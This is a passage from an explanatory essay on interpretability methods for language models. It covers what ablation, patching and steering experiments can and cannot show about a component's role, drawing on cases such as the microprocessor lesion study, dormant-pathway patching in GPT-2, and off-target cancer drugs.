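One possible reply from supporters of sparse autoencoders, which Wu and colleagues also make, is that automatic labels are often shallow, so the benchmark may have tested features on concepts they don't represent. That is a fair objection to the original score of 0.165, but choosing features by how well they detect the concept should have removed much of the problem, and it didn't help. Choosing features by their effect on the output might still help.

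O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary might contain more precise features, which is reasonable given that theirs had only 24,576. They also suggest steering only when a prompt looks unsafe. This would make the method more useful, but it wouldn't make the feature more selective, because the damage tests would mostly run without steering.

The strongest objection to treating a narrow gap as evidence against a specific mechanism is that the intervention may have been too strong. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the best steering strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded activation on ordinary text. Damage at that strength is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal levels. Ablating the feature on texts where it is active would test its normal role, and a gap there would support a specific mechanism even if steering always caused damage.

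A wide safe range is not enough to support the claim of control either. Anthropic's 29 features left knowledge scores intact over a range of strengths, but Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with almost no effect would do the same.

When a gap is missing, it makes sense to try lower doses and the opposite sign first, because they need only a few more runs. Testing for backups can mean trying many combinations of components.

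| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too high from the start | Damage at the lowest dose tested | Halve the lowest dose until effect and damage both disappear |
| Wrong sign or layer | Damage or no change, without the target effect | Run both signs at several layers, then confirm on new prompts |
| Badly estimated direction | Flat or delayed effect | Estimate the direction again from separate halves of the data |
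| Component that everything depends on | Unrelated behaviours fail together, but matched controls do little harm | Add unrelated damage tests and compare with random components |
| Component that several functions share | One or two behaviours fail with the target, and the rest survive | Report each onset separately, then test a revised hypothesis on new examples |
| Backup components | Patching works but ablation does not, or the effect begins late | Freeze later components, or ablate the suspected backups together |

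## When does a wide gap mislead?

A researcher can measure a wide selectivity gap correctly and still be wrong about what the component does. Suppose ablating an attention head harms arithmetic long before it harms anything else. The researcher might make three claims:

1. The model's arithmetic depends on the head.
2. Arithmetic depends on the head more than other abilities do.
3. The head adds numbers.

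The ablation supports the first claim and the wide gap supports the second. Neither is much evidence for the third, because we would see the same gap if the head instead carried the first number to where later layers compute the sum, or made numerals more likely as answers.

In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a gap favoured a specific mechanism because generic disruption rarely produces a gap. But if the gap has probability 0.6 whether the component adds numbers or carries a number, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the gap doesn't change the odds between those two explanations. A double dissociation has the same limit, since it also shows only which behaviours need the component.

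### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. They attribute this difference to sudden silencing also disrupting the circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region does. If the bird otherwise behaved normally, the silencing would look very selective, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that the region produces the song. The recovery doesn't settle the region's role either, since another region may have taken over.

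A network's weights don't change during an experiment, so it can't relearn a lost ability as a bird might. But zeroing a component can mislead in a similar way if later layers rely on a part of its output that is the same for every prompt. Replacing the output with its average across prompts keeps that constant part and removes only what varies with the input. If arithmetic fails after zeroing but survives averaging, the component probably supplied a constant that arithmetic needs rather than information about the numbers.

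Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. For example, a researcher could run a model on 3 + 4 and patch in an attention head's output from 5 + 1. If the patch fully replaces whatever the head carries, the model's answer should depend on which role the head plays.

| What the head carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
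| The first number | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| The second number | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| The finished sum | 6 |
| Nothing that distinguishes the two problems | 7 |

Ablating the head could produce the same gap in the first three cases. A specific wrong answer that the researcher predicted is therefore much better evidence of a role than a general loss of accuracy.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers already understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the remaining 385, disabling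 some stopped only one game and disabling the others stopped two.

A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is perfectly selective across these three games, because removing it completely leaves the other two unharmed. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of binary addition, and none of them is specialised for Donkey Kong. The pattern is also unlikely to hold for other games. The second claim is therefore true of the three games tested but could be false of a fourth, and the third claim is false.

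Recording the transistors' activity did not correct the mistake. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five examples in Jonas and Kording's paper have no direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. The games it ran involve too many operations at once, as do many tests of language models. Comparing addition with subtraction on the same numbers would isolate an operation better than comparing arithmetic with grammar.

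The analogy between the processor and a language model is imperfect. Each transistor was either working or disabled, so there was no dose series, and a language model can sometimes compensate for a lost component. But the processor's design is known, so there is no doubt that the inference was wrong.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

After finding the 13 cleanly selective sets of attention heads described earlier, Quirke looked for stronger evidence of what the heads do. A simple classifier identified the task family from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, so those outputs contained information about the task family. Quirke also ablated heads and restored their original outputs at certain positions in the same prompt, to see when the model depended on them.

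The most demanding test was to move a head's state from a prompt that requires one computation to a matched prompt that requires another. If the head determines which computation the model performs, the model should switch to the one the first prompt requires.

Clock-time arithmetic in Qwen was a promising case because ablating the five selected heads damaged it nearly four times as much as it damaged the worst-hit control. Restoring the leading head's output repaired 82% of the damage when done while the model processed the prompt, and 6% when done while it produced the answer. The head therefore matters at the stage when the model would have to select addition or subtraction.

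Quirke copied this head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source and target prompts asked for the same computation but differed in other details, the source answer rose by 1.338 nats, or a factor of 3.8. A change of operation can't explain the control's rise, so the first result doesn't show that the head carries an instruction to add. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved general information about the source prompt, which is plausible for a head in the first layer because no other component has processed the tokens it reads.

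Quirke reports transfer tests on eight heads or sets of heads that the model needed while processing the prompt, and none passed. In five cases, the likelihood of the source answer fell or barely changed. In the other three, including the clock-time head, the effect was too broad to count as a change of computation.

One of the 13 clean results also lost its selectivity. In the first test, ablating Qwen's arithmetic heads raised the loss by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on other tasks. In a larger test that counted exact answers, ablation damaged 9.2% of 120 arithmetic prompts and 10.0% of the prompts in the worst control task, mostly those involving clock times. Restoring the leading arithmetic head at the answer positions repaired all the damage from ablating it, but restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. This head seems to support the answer as the model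 produces it rather than select the operation. Llama's digit-property heads stayed more selective, with damage to 7.5% of prompts on the target task and 2.5% on the worst control.

Quirke states several limits. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Each task family had 25 prompts built from fixed templates, and many transfer results have no confidence intervals. The main test covered only attention heads, so feed-forward blocks or larger groups of components may determine which computation the model uses.

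It is also uncertain whether the transfer test could have detected such a choice. In Qwen, steering along a direction computed from examples of a comparison task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a small transformer to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, steering overrode the instruction in the prompt and raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs were inconclusive, and the successful one steered the residual stream rather than a single head.

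These results make the failed transfers weak evidence against the third claim. A head could carry the choice of operation and still fail to override the target prompt, because all the other heads have access to that prompt's wording. The clock-time result is more informative because the control provides evidence that the head carries something else.

### An edit through an unused route

An intervention can also change a behaviour through a connection that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this a dormant pathway. The following example is a simplified version of theirs.

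A model has to report a value x, which is either 1 or −1. One of its components computes two numbers, p and q. The first always equals x, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond to any other value. The model gets its answer by a route that bypasses the component:

output = x + 2q

When x is 1, the component's activation is (1, 0) and the output is 1. When x is −1, the activation is (−1, 0) and the output is −1. Now take the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 and patch along it from the second input into the first. The patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies along d, which is 1/√2 on the first input and −1/√2 on the second. It therefore adds

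(−1/√2 − 1/√2) d = (−1, −1)

The activation becomes (0, −1) and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, exactly as if the model had received the other input.

| Patch into the first input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| p only | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| q only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Whole component | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch works because p differs between the inputs and q can affect the output. In a normal run, neither number does both.

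This edit could have a very wide gap. Applying a fraction t of the patch gives an output of 1 − 2t, so the answer changes sign once t exceeds 1/2. If no other behaviour responds to q, the patch damages none of them at any value of t. A random control might also miss the problem, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would rarely combine two such numbers so effectively.

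Makelov and colleagues found an edit of this kind in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone but stops before the recipient's name, which the model should fill in as "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal. A feed-forward block between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute very little.

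Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that block for a direction that would reverse the signal. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation have no effect on the output. They compared the direction they found with one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

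| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the signal in normal use. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed where the network has learned nothing.

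Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such edits illusions. The edit in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the preference halfway is still important.

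Another experiment changed facts in a larger GPT-2 model, for instance by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. This is a serious weakness, because such a direction may have no effect on any other fact.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a good direction. Their example is a network with three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) whose output is twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the faithful direction, since it carries x to the output. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that without the disconnected part of this direction, the output reaches only 1.8.

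That calculation leaves a vector shorter than the unit vector that patching requires, and rescaling it to unit length returns the output to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the illusion larger. The check still has a problem in this network because it also gives 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory. With a single output, the connected part of every direction lies on the same line. The check works in the two-number example above because the real route bypasses the component, and the same seems to be true of the feed-forward block in GPT-2.

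The two sides agree on more than the reply's title suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching produced the intended answer about 4% of the time in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The two sides disagree about whether an edit that works in the block is misleading or an interesting fact about the network. It is misleading as evidence of how the model normally does the task, and patching the whole block is the simplest way to check for this problem.

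### Removing the supposed target

A drug can also have a useful range of doses even if it works through something other than its supposed target. Cancer researchers can test for this by removing the target from cells and repeating the treatment. If the drug kills cells by blocking that target, cells without the target should not respond.

In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used gene editing to disable MELK, a protein that several kinds of cancer supposedly needed to grow. Cancer cells without MELK grew normally, and a drug designed to inhibit MELK still stopped them from dividing.

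The group then extended the test to other drugs and reported, in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019), that every drug they tested worked as well without its supposed target as with it. According to the review *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, they tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins. One of the drugs, OTS964, turned out to inhibit a different protein, CDK11.

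Researchers now use OTS964 to study CDK11. In *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney*, a dose of 25 mg per kilogram raised the median survival of mice with tumours from 37.0 to 46.5 days. The researchers chose that dose because 40 to 100 mg had severely suppressed bone marrow in earlier studies. The drug's useful range was the same when scientists were wrong about its target, so they could not have used the range to identify the right protein.

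The equivalent test in a network is to ablate the component through which steering is thought to work and repeat the dose series. Suppose steering makes a model multiply instead of add, starting at a dose of 2, and a researcher thinks it works through one later head. If the effect still begins at 2 with that head ablated, the explanation is probably wrong, but if it begins at 8 or never begins, the head probably matters. The researcher should also ablate random heads, in case any ablation delays the effect, and measure again the dose at which damage begins, since an ablated network may be more fragile.

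The disabled component has to come after the point of steering. Adding a neuron's vector directly to the residual stream bypasses the neuron, so the effect would remain after the neuron was removed, even if the neuron normally controlled the behaviour. The test also fails if the ablation alone produces the target effect, because steering then has nothing left to change. It works best when steering adds a behaviour that the unsteered model doesn't show.

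The experiment with random weights in GPT-2 is similar to Lin and colleagues' experiment but answers a different question. Lin and colleagues removed the drug's target and kept the drug the same. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in the randomised block, so they tested whether the search can succeed without a learned mechanism.

### Matching the test to the error

| Possible error | Further test |
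|---|---|
| The component serves an operation that untested behaviours also need | Test new behaviours, including pairs that differ in one operation |
| Removing the component upset later layers that rely on its steady output | Replace the output with its average and compare with zeroing |
| The component carries general information about the prompt, not the operation | Move its state to another prompt, with a control that keeps the operation the same |
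| The component carries an input or the finished answer, and does not compute it | Patch it between problems for which each role predicts a different answer |
| The edit works through a route the network does not normally use | Patch the whole component, then remove the disconnected part of the direction |
| Steering works through a different component | Disable the supposed component and repeat the dose series |

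When a direction inside a component has a large effect, patching the whole component is a good first step because it takes only one more run per pair of prompts. A transfer test takes more work because it needs matched prompts and several controls, and a failure means little until the researcher has shown that the same test can succeed on a component of the same kind.
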